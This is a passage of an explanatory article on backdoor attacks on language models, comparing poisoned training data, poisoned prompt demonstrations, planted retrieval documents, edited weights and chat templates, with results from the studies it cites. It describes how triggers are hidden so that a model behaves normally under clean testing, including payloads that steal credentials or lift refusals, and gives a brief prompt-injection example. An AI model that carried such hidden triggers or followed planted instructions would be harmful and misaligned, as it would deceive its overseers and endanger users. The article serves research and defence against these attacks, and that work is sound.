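# Backdoor attacks on language models with and without training: poisoned prompts and retrieved documents compared with poisoned training data

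## What a backdoor is and where one can be placed

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a phrase, a writing style or sometimes a kind of situation. The payload is whatever the attacker wants the system to say or do when the trigger is present, such as giving a film review the wrong label or an answer that the model would normally refuse to give. Someone who tests the system without knowing the trigger sees a model that works normally.

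Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), identify BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, as the first backdoor attack. Its inventors added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and misclassified any image that carried it.

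An attack like that requires some control over training. Language models gave attackers another option, because the text a model receives during use also guides its behavior. An attacker can plant the backdoor in that text without changing the model.

### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining, when the model goes through an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers then turn it into a usable assistant through post-training, typically in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback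 (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and further training rewards the model for the kind they preferred. The weights usually don't change after that.

Behaviour can still change, though. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, called demonstrations. If a prompt contains five customer complaints, each followed by the department that should handle it, the model will probably route a sixth complaint correctly. It loses this skill when the demonstrations are removed, because the model's weights haven't changed.

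Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, brings in documents. The system fetches passages from a collection, places them in the prompt, and has the model answer with their help. A component called the retriever does the fetching. In the notation of Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, an encoder $E$ turns the query $q$ and every document $D_i$ into a vector, a function $\sigma$ scores how similar two vectors are, and the retriever returns the $k$ documents with the highest scores:

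$$R(q, D) = \mathrm{Top}_k\,\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}$$

RAG is attractive because an operator can update the information a system uses by editing its document collection, without retraining the model. An attacker who can get a document into the collection can also change that information without retraining.

### Weights or context

All of this fits into one line. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $q$ for the user's query, and $c$ for the context, meaning everything else the model reads: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), demonstrations, retrieved documents, stored memories. The output is

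$$y = F(\theta, c, q)$$

Now write $q \oplus t$ for a query with the trigger $t$ inserted, and $p$ for the payload. For a training-time backdoor the attacker replaces $\theta$ with altered weights $\theta'$ such that

$$F(\theta', c, q \oplus t) = p \quad \text{while} \quad F(\theta', c, q) \approx F(\theta, c, q)$$

For an inference-time backdoor the attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and replaces the context:

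$$F(\theta, c', q \oplus t) = p \quad \text{while} \quad F(\theta, c', q) \approx F(\theta, c, q)$$

A backdoor can be placed in a model's weights or in the context it reads. Both kinds have the same structure and deliver their payload when the model is used. A backdoor in the weights is present in every copy of the model. One in the context affects only the systems that read it, but it can remain after the model is replaced, since the new model will read the same text.

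In RAG, the context depends on the query, so $c = R(q, D)$. If a planted document ranks in the top $k$ only when the trigger is present, then for every clean query the model receives exactly the input it would have received without the attack. The approximate equality therefore becomes exact, apart from ordinary randomness in the output, and testing the model's answers on clean queries, however many, cannot reveal the attack.

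### A shop assistant with a favourite brand

Suppose an online shop has a chat assistant that helps customers choose a kettle by comparing those in stock on price and quality. Someone working for Halden, one of the kettle brands, wants the assistant to recommend a Halden kettle whenever the customer's message contains a code phrase, and to give fair advice otherwise. The code phrase is the trigger and the slanted recommendation is the payload.

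*ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, distinguishes backdoors that the attacker triggers from those that a user triggers unknowingly. An attacker might type the phrase himself to embarrass the model's provider or to make an AI agent do damage. The Halden scheme is meant to advertise kettles, and if the attacker typed the phrase, only he would see the advertisement. It therefore needs a phrase that real customers will type without suspecting anything, such as a slogan from a discount voucher.

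An attacker can place a backdoor in the training data. If the shop fine-tunes its model on old chat transcripts, the attacker can slip in some where the customer uses the slogan and the assistant recommends Halden, alongside others with no slogan and even-handed advice. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model learns the link. Because the trigger almost never occurs in natural text, the easiest way for training to reduce the error on the poisoned examples is to link the trigger directly to the payload and ignore the rest of the message. The clean examples preserve the model's normal behaviour.

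To do this, the attacker must control part of the training data, but he doesn't need access to the finished model or to the shop's systems when a customer shows up. He can also poison data other than transcripts. Vassilev and colleagues point out that publishers of pretraining datasets may supply a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their pages with his own. They add that instruction tuning and RLHF may draw on contributions from large numbers of people. An outside firm that trains the model and hands it over has even more power because it controls the weights directly.

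An attacker can also place the backdoor in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The shop's prompt contains eight sample conversations that show the assistant the right tone and format. The attacker rewrites three of them so that the customer mentions the slogan and the assistant picks Halden. The model reads all eight before every new question and can pick up the slogan rule just as it picks up the tone. This attack requires write access to the prompt, so the attacker could be an employee, the agency that wrote the prompt, or whoever sold the shop a ready-made one. A customer using the chat can at most poison his own conversation.

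Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities for attacks on generative systems: control of training data, control of the model, the ability to send queries, and control of outside resources that the model reads at run time. This official scheme has no separate entry for an attacker who writes the prompt, although a whole family of attacks depends on that ability.

In the final case, the attacker leaves the prompt unchanged as well. The assistant searches a collection of product sheets and customer reviews and adds the five best matches to the model's context. The attacker submits a review that praises Halden in wording close to the slogan. When a customer's message contains the slogan, the review scores high enough to be among those five. Without the slogan, the review should rank below ordinary reviews and never reach the model. The retriever thus detects the trigger, and the language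 model answers from the text it is given.

The attacker needs to control one or more documents for this. If the shop accepts reviews from the public, anyone with an account can add one. The hard part is predicting how the retriever will rank the review. With white-box access, an attacker can inspect the component he is attacking, in this case the retriever, and calculate the scores. This is realistic when the shop uses a publicly available retriever. With black-box access, he cannot inspect the component.

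A backdoor can be hidden in more places than these three. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pretraining, instruction tuning, RLHF and in-context learning among the points of entry. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) adds system prompts and shared adapters, which are small sets of weights that people download and attach to a model they already have.

### How researchers keep score

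Almost every paper on the subject reports two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's result. Clean accuracy is the system's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A useful backdoor needs both to be high. A Halden assistant that recommends Halden to everybody has a perfect ASR, but people would soon notice and stop using it.

To score the kettle attack, a tester could add the slogan to 200 customer questions and count how often the assistant recommends Halden. If it does so 180 times, the attack success rate (ASR) is 90%. Suppose the tester then runs the same questions without the slogan and the assistant still recommends Halden 50 times, perhaps because Halden makes a decent kettle. The slogan has then raised the rate by 65 percentage points, from 25% to 90%. Without that baseline, an ASR can overstate an attack's effect, especially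 when the model might well have produced the payload by itself.

Papers also define attack success rate (ASR) differently, so comparing their numbers directly makes little sense. For text classification, *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) defines ASR as the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label. Makhlouf and colleagues study a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals, so they count as a success any answer to a harmful request that isn't a refusal. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses no trigger and reports the share of targeted questions that get the attacker's chosen wrong answer.

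Clean accuracy is even harder to interpret. In the experiment by Makhlouf and colleagues, the small model TinyLlama scored 98.7%, which means it kept refusing harmful requests when the trigger was absent. The score doesn't measure whether the model could still do arithmetic or summarise a letter. A backdoor can damage abilities that nobody is measuring. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an older model, GPT2-XL, on poisoned data for a sentiment task, using all 67,349 available examples. The ASR was 99.37%, but the model's score on an unrelated question-answering task dropped by 29%.

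Most of the founding papers on attacks without training date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Even the 2026 experiments by Makhlouf and colleagues used GPT-2, TinyLlama, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The percentages from these experiments show that an attack design can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it would work on a current model.

### Backdoors, targeted corruption and prompt injection

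Attackers can plant text for purposes other than a backdoor, and the literature is careless about the difference.

Suppose the Halden agent stops using slogans and wants everyone who asks "which kettle is best for a small kitchen?" to hear the name Halden. He plants reviews that match this question, and any customer who asks it gets the slanted answer without using a code phrase. This attack corrupts the answer to one targeted question, as PoisonedRAG does.

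A trigger usually works with many different questions, so the small-kitchen question is not a trigger in the usual sense, though there is some case for calling it one. The slogan works when a customer attaches it to a question about kettles, toasters or delivery times, whereas the small-kitchen reviews work for that question and similar ones. The distinction is less clear when the trigger is an everyday word. Vassilev and colleagues define targeted poisoning in their glossary as a change to the predictions on a small number of chosen samples, yet one of their examples is a model that fails on any query containing a particular trigger word. By their own definitions, that looks much more like a backdoor.

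Prompt injection is a different attack, in which the attacker hides instructions in text that the model should treat as data, and the model follows them. For example, a review could tell the assistant to disregard its guidelines and recommend Halden. A review that falsely reports that Halden won every laboratory test is not an injection, because it contains no instruction. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

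These categories overlap because they are defined by different properties. An attack is a backdoor if its effect depends on a trigger, and a prompt injection if the planted text contains instructions. A review that surfaces only with the slogan and contains an instruction is both. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reasonably finds "a huge overlap" between inference-time backdoors and prompt injection, but neither category contains the other.

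Tran and colleagues distinguish corpus poisoning, backdoors, and prompt injection more clearly than most, by what the planted document does. In corpus poisoning, which means planting documents in the collection that a RAG system searches, the document serves as misleading evidence. In a backdoor it provides context tied to a trigger, and in prompt injection it carries instructions. Even so, "corpus poisoning" refers to a place where an attacker can plant material, and a document-borne backdoor uses the same place.

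The word "poison" is ambiguous. In its broad sense, it covers any text that an attacker plants in training data, a prompt, a document collection or a memory. The NIST glossary restricts poisoning attacks to the training stage, which excludes PoisonedRAG. Vassilev and colleagues instead classify PoisonedRAG as indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive through an outside resource. Zou and colleagues would disagree, since they present PoisonedRAG, their method, as an alternative to injected instructions.

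### Two classifications and some awkward cases

Zhao and colleagues sort backdoor attacks by how much fine-tuning the attacker has to do. In full-parameter fine-tuning he updates all of the model's weights on poisoned data. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning he freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. The best-known method of this kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

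$$W' = W + AB$$

where $A$ has size $d \times r$, $B$ has size $r \times k$, and $r$ is small. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 8$, that means training 65,536 numbers in place of about 16.8 million. The remaining class, no fine-tuning, covers attacks that work through malicious instructions or demonstrations.

As a rough guide to the attacker's computing bill this is sensible. As a guide to where the backdoor lives it breaks down, as some of the survey's own placements show:

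| Attack | What the attacker alters | Class in the survey by Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training on poisoned data | All the weights | Full-parameter |
| Poisoned LoRA adapter | A small set of added weights | Parameter-efficient |
| BadEdit | A few layers' weights, by calculation | Full-parameter |
| PoisonedRAG | The document collection | Full-parameter |
| Poisoned demonstrations | The prompt | No fine-tuning |
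| Activation steering | Internal signals while the model runs | No fine-tuning |

The PoisonedRAG entry is just wrong. The attack involves no fine-tuning of any kind, and without a trigger it isn't a backdoor either.

Tran and colleagues use a simpler division for RAG systems. In a test-time backdoor, the attacker cannot modify any weights and instead plants documents, sometimes together with a doctored prompt. In a training-time backdoor, the attacker trains the trigger into a component. This matches the distinction between weights and context, except that a RAG system can have two sets of weights, since the retriever is often a trained model too. The Halden agent could leave the language model untouched and supply a retriever trained to return his reviews in response to the slogan. An operator who checks only the language model would miss the backdoor.

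Direct weight editing is the standard borderline case. BadEdit, the method of Li and colleagues, treats certain layers of the model as a lookup table, in which a matrix $W$ turns a "key" (the model's internal representation of some text) into a "value" that steers the output. The attacker collects the keys $K_b$ that the trigger produces in various sentences, works out the values $V_b$ that would lead to the payload, and looks for a change $\Delta$ to the matrix that links them while disturbing the existing pairs $K$ and $V$ as little as possible:

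$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert (W+\Delta)K - V \rVert + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_b - V_b \rVert$$

Li and colleagues report that 15 samples and about 120 seconds were enough to insert a backdoor by editing a model's parameters $\theta$. This method involves no ordinary training run and no poisoned dataset that a developer might come across, so the attacker has to obtain a clean model, edit it, and persuade people to use the edited copy. The backdoor is still stored in $\theta$, however, and to the victim the model resembles any other backdoored model.

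Activation steering fits the formula less well because it changes neither $\theta$ nor $c$. The attacker adds a vector to the model's internal activations as it runs, which requires control of the software running the model.

Chat models come with a chat template, a short script that wraps each message in markers showing who is speaking. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a conditional instruction to this script, which then inserts the instruction into the system prompt of every conversation without the user noticing. Unlike BadEdit, this attack never changes the weights, so by the formula it is an inference-time backdoor. But the shop would receive it inside a model download, just as it would a backdoor in the weights, and comparing the weight file with the developer's original would not reveal it.

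## How poisoned training data puts a backdoor into the weights

An attacker who slips doctored transcripts into the shop's fine-tuning data leaves the training to the shop. The shop uses its usual software and, as usual, trains the model to predict the training text well. The attack works because a model with the backdoor predicts the poisoned text better than a model without it.

### The training objective

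For a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ is

$$\ell(\theta; x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This number is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that actually came next. Training works through the data in batches. After each batch it computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is poison, training as a whole minimises a weighted sum, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write as

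$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ and $L_{\text{poison}}$ are the average losses on clean and poisoned text.

At first the model gives the answer in a poisoned transcript a low probability, so the loss is high. Each training step on such a transcript makes the model more likely to pick Halden (the payload) after the slogan (the trigger). The clean transcripts never penalise this choice, because none of them contains the slogan, so the same weights can lower the loss on both kinds of transcript. The model learns the slogan rule the same way it learns anything else in the data, such as the shop's returns policy, and the rule stays in the weights when training ends.

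Clean data even help the attacker, because they teach the model to withhold the payload when the trigger is absent, which makes the backdoor much harder to catch. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to add a hidden command to its work once the date in the system prompt reached a chosen year. The command uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. With at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor added the command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 met that limit.

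The factor $\varepsilon$ looks like good news for developers. Near weights $\theta_0$ that minimise the clean loss, Halder and colleagues show that a little poison moves the minimum by roughly

$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} g$$

Here $g$ is the poison gradient minus the clean gradient at $\theta_0$, and the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the clean loss curves around that point. Halving the share of poison halves the shift. By this reasoning, a developer could make the effect of a fixed amount of poison negligible by adding enough clean text.

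But the shift also depends on $H^{-1}$, which is very large in any direction where the clean loss is nearly flat. The link between a trigger and its payload probably lies in such a direction, since text without the trigger gives about the same loss whether or not the link exists. This is only an intuition. Halder and colleagues corrupt part of the pretraining text and measure how much worse the model gets on clean text, but they don't apply the formula to backdoors, and the damage they found did not follow the $\varepsilon^2$ law that the formula implies. If the intuition is right, the number of poisoned documents should matter more than their share of the data.

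### 72 models and 250 documents

Earlier work on pretraining poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, for example 0.1%. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, that means 260 million poisoned tokens, a large amount to insert unnoticed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead tested a fixed number of poisoned documents.

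They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that researchers call Chinchilla-optimal because a 2022 study found it to be a good way to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each amount, for a total of 72 models.

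Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a payload of several hundred random tokens. The team scattered these documents at random through the training data.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is of little value to an attacker, since at best it makes the model useless to whoever types the trigger. Gibberish was chosen because it can be measured straight away, without waiting for post-training. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can't be measured that early, because a base model without safety training will continue a harmful text anyway.

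Souly and colleagues tested the attack by appending the trigger to 300 test prompts and comparing the perplexity of the output with that of output without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

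With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model. The 13B model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600M model, but this made no visible difference.

The description "near-constant" is based on tests of only three counts of poisoned documents. The threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents and could vary with model size within that range. The training curves suggest that it doesn't vary much, because the backdoor emerged after a similar number of poisoned documents in small and large models, especially in the runs with 500.

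Souly and colleagues then tested a different payload, a switch from English to German after the trigger. They trained it into Pythia, an open 6.9B model with published intermediate checkpoints, by resuming pretraining from the halfway point. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate (ASR) again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor when they made up half of each poisoned batch than when they made up a tenth. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data.

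In a further test, they fed entirely poisoned batches to three Pythia checkpoints, one early, one halfway and one almost at the end of pretraining. All three reached a high ASR after four batches of 1,024 sequences, or about 4,100 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. Packing poison this densely wastes some of it, so 4,100 overstates how many the German payload needs. But the result still shows that, even within this study, the figure of 250 is specific to one payload and one way of spreading the poison.

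Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. After at least 1,700 more steps, the ASR had dropped by an amount that depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed in the poison. In one series, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. They compared only three mixtures and do not draw a rule from them. Training aimed at the payload worked much faster. German questions paired with English answers cut the ASR to almost zero on Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% on a backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. A developer would need some idea of the payload to write those examples.

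### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed. For a given number of poisoned examples, the ASR barely moved when they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted a curve to these runs:

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

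where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the whole dataset. By this curve, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. A hundred times more data costs the attacker four more examples. The exact formula deserves little trust, since, as the team points out, many other functions would fit about as well.

They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, this time with the language switch. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80% at every dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, mattered much more. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 as they cut the learning rate by a factor of 16. The number needed is therefore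 nearly constant as the amount of clean data changes, but it varies with most other factors.

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger training datasets offer more places to plant documents while the number an attacker needs stays the same. That follows if the number also stays the same at larger scales and for payloads an attacker would want. Anthropic's own account of the study limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the result makes such attacks more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

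### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a payload an attacker would want in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both this paper and the 250-document study. The target was an agent, meaning a model connected to software that carries out its output, in this case as commands in a computer's terminal. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change that script at any time, so one memorised command gives him lasting control over what happens on the user's machine.

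The team trained Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Every model then went through three stages of clean post-training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples of terminal work, general tasks and safe answers. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler relative of RLHF that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The third was reinforcement learning on terminal tasks that a program can check. The attacker altered only the pretraining text and knew nothing about the later stages.

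Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that practically never occurs in normal text, so the attacker must place it where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The other was an ordinary string, any file path containing a particular company's name, so people at that company would set off the backdoor themselves by asking the agent to work in their own folders.

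For the main attack success rate (ASR), the team ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if the command appeared in at least one run. They also report the share of individual runs that produced the command. The figures below are averages over three seeds, measured after all post-training, and use the more effective of two ways of writing the poison.

| Model size | Ordinary string, 32 tries | Ordinary string, single try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
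|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The averages hide a lot of luck. For the 1.7B model with the ordinary string, the three seeds ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Hu and colleagues defend the 32 tries on the ground that a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for file paths that a company's staff type all day. It is more generous for a rare string that the attacker has to plant. The extra tries also help him less than one might expect. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, with probability $p$ per try, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

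$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

In one of the 4B runs with the rare string, single tries succeeded 3.96% of the time, so the formula gives about 73%, but the measured figure was 20.0%. The backdoor must have fired repeatedly on a minority of prompts and almost never on the rest.

The poisoned models looked normal on ordinary inputs. After post-training, they never produced the command on a standard set of terminal tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on the test prompts with the trigger removed. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The models had also learned a general pattern, since after supervised fine-tuning the ordinary-string trigger worked 92.0% of the time on paths that appeared in no poisoned document, compared with 92.2% on paths that did.

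### Stating the rule or showing it

The way the attacker wrote the poison made a large difference. In what Hu and colleagues call demonstration-based poisoning, each document imitates a chat in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant answers with the command. Declaration-based documents look like manuals, forum answers or notes on software changes. They contain no chat and state as fact that the trigger calls for the command.

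Declarations taught the 4B model the behaviour better than examples of it (demonstrations) did. With the ordinary string, declarations led to 92.7% and demonstrations to 3.2%. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of responding, which clean chats in post-training then overwrite, while declarations teach a belief that post-training never contradicts. An attacker also can't know which chat format the developer will use, so the team wrote the demonstrations in 32 other formats, whereas a fact stated in plain prose doesn't depend on a format. The explanation sounds plausible, but the team wrote declarations in 50 styles and demonstrations in only 20, and the greater variety may also have helped the declarations survive.

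Declarations are also harder to filter out of training data, because a dull paragraph of documentation stands out less than a fake chat log with a suspicious command.

### 250 documents against 500,000

The 0.1% in the title result amounts to about 500,000 poisoned documents in the main experiments. Hu and colleagues also trained a 4B model with 0.0005% poison, which they report as 2,500 documents, and 0.1% is 200 times as much. The estimate also matches how they generated the documents, from 20 subject areas with 500 topics each, in 50 styles.

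| | Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13B | 4B |
| Training text for that model | 260 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Payload | Gibberish | A command that fetches and runs a script |
| Poison behind the headline result | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | About 500,000 documents, 100 million tokens |
| Training between poison and test | None in the main runs | Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning |
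| What counts as success | Perplexity rises by more than 50 | The command appears in at least one of 32 tries |
| Result with 250 documents | Success at every size | 0.0% in all five runs |

The agentic backdoor used 2,000 times as many documents, but only about 240 times as many tokens, because its documents were shorter. The claim that 250 documents can backdoor a language model is true for a simple payload but not for backdoors in general. The five failed runs are the most direct evidence of this. They covered all three model sizes and both triggers, though not every combination, and each used one seed.

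Hu and colleagues emphasise that the backdoor survived at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. In that run, the rare trigger string produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, against none without the trigger. But this was a single seed, and its rate was higher than the 0.8% reached with 50,000 poisoned documents, a difference the team attributes to noise. Counting each attempt separately, the success rate was 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000. So 2,500 poisoned documents can leave a detectable trace in a 4B model, but an attacker would get very little use out of it.

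Several things could explain the gap between 250 and 500,000 documents. Almost any nonsense counts as gibberish, whereas the command has to contain the attacker's exact web address. The gibberish backdoor also had no post-training before its main test. The metric can't be the main reason, because 250 documents still scored zero under a lenient standard of 32 tries per prompt. The effects of payload and post-training can't be separated using these two papers, since both differed between them. Even with 500,000 documents, the 4B base model rarely produced the command in response to the rare string before it had learned the chat format. A zero at the end could therefore mean either that the model never learned the rule from 250 documents or that it learned the rule and lost it. Putting the gibberish payload through the agent pipeline would help to separate the causes.

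The agentic paper's review of earlier work wrongly lists the 250-document study among those whose backdoors survived later fine-tuning and DPO. In that study, Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and the Pythia backdoor nearly disappeared in their small simulation of it.

It is also unclear whether the near-constant number of poisoned documents holds for the agentic payload. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the final ASR was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model. The 1.7B result is higher than the 4.0% average for the same model size with ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger corpus. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the corpus explains these results, which may well be mostly noise because each run used only one seed.

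The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable. At the 0.1% rate, the agentic backdoor grew stronger with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, based on three sizes that span a factor of seven. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend for poison in public discussions, which made models somewhat more likely to prefer one named entity over another, without any trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a 65M model kept about 40% of the effect, while models of 709M and 1.3B kept less than 15%. The findings can both be right, because a general preference may be easier to remove than a rule about a rare situation. But extrapolating directly from 4B parameters to a frontier model looks rash. The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments has 13B parameters, far below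 frontier scale. Neither team has tested the extra stage of training on high-quality text that many developers now insert before post-training.

### Poisoning only the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can vary the payload and repeat the experiment far more often. The attacker needs access to a smaller and usually better guarded dataset, but needs very few poisoned examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an attack success rate above 90% with 90 poisoned examples in a dataset of 24,500. Those 90 were 2% of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

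Poisoned examples don't need to contain harmful answers. *The 'Sure' Trap* describes a compliance-only backdoor, in which the attacker adds a single trigger word to some harmful requests and pairs each with the one-word answer "Sure". A filter that looks for harmful answers in the training data therefore finds none. The researchers also added an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, and mixed everything into a harmless instruction dataset of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

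One experiment tested Llama models of 1B and 8B parameters on 100 harmful requests that the original models had refused. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, the models began nearly every answer to a triggered request with "Sure", and in 60 to 80% of cases they went on to give the harmful answer. For the 1B model, the rate without the trigger stayed below 15%. The fine-tuning data contained no harmful answers, so the models could already produce them, and the opening word was apparently enough to get them past the refusal.

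GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to open with "Sure", but it ended its answer there, so its ASR was close to zero. The researchers credit its stronger safety training, which is possible, but they can't inspect the model to check. In a variant where the attacker attached the trigger only to harmless requests, Llama 1B still gave harmful answers to about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without it. The opening word now took about 150 poisoned examples to become reliable.

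Here too, a payload that involves an action requires more poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data, and counted the credential-stealing backdoor as learned if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was some ten to twenty times higher than in the experiments with refusals or German. The trigger may also contribute to this difference. Every conversation in this setup, clean or poisoned, states a year, so the model has to learn which years activate the backdoor, rather than just detect whether a rare word is present.

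Later clean training weakens some of these backdoors much more than others. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean DPO disabled the refusal backdoor, whereas DPO left the agentic backdoor of Hu and colleagues almost untouched. This is probably because the preference pairs in both cases concerned harmful requests. Such pairs contradict a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers but are unrelated to a terminal command. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports a partial reduction in agents backdoored with 2,500 poisoned examples. Clean fine-tuning cut the ASR from 100% to 40% for a 7B model and 49% for a 3B model. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the rates were slightly higher, at 44% and 55%.

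Near the threshold, whether the attack works can depend on chance. Pallakonda and colleagues trained one configuration with four random seeds, and the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, so a developer watching the loss would have seen little sign of this difference.

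## Backdoors carried by the examples and instructions in a prompt

An attacker who cannot change the training data may still be able to change the prompt. In the shop's case, the attacker tampers with three of the eight sample conversations, and the attack lasts until someone removes those three.

### How a few examples teach a rule

When a language model works as a classifier, it gives each possible label a probability, and the system takes the most probable one. With demonstrations $d_1, \dots, d_k$ in the prompt, each made up of a text and its label, the answer to a query $q$ is

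$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p_\theta(y \mid d_1, \dots, d_k, q)$$

The attacker edits some of the demonstrations so that the trigger repeatedly appears with the attacker's chosen label. The model tends to continue patterns in its prompt, so that label becomes more probable when the query $q$ also contains the trigger.

*ICLShield* (2025), a paper on defences, explains this with the hypothesis that the model learns two things from a poisoned prompt at once, the real task and the attacker's rule. In simplified form, its answer to a triggered query is a mixture:

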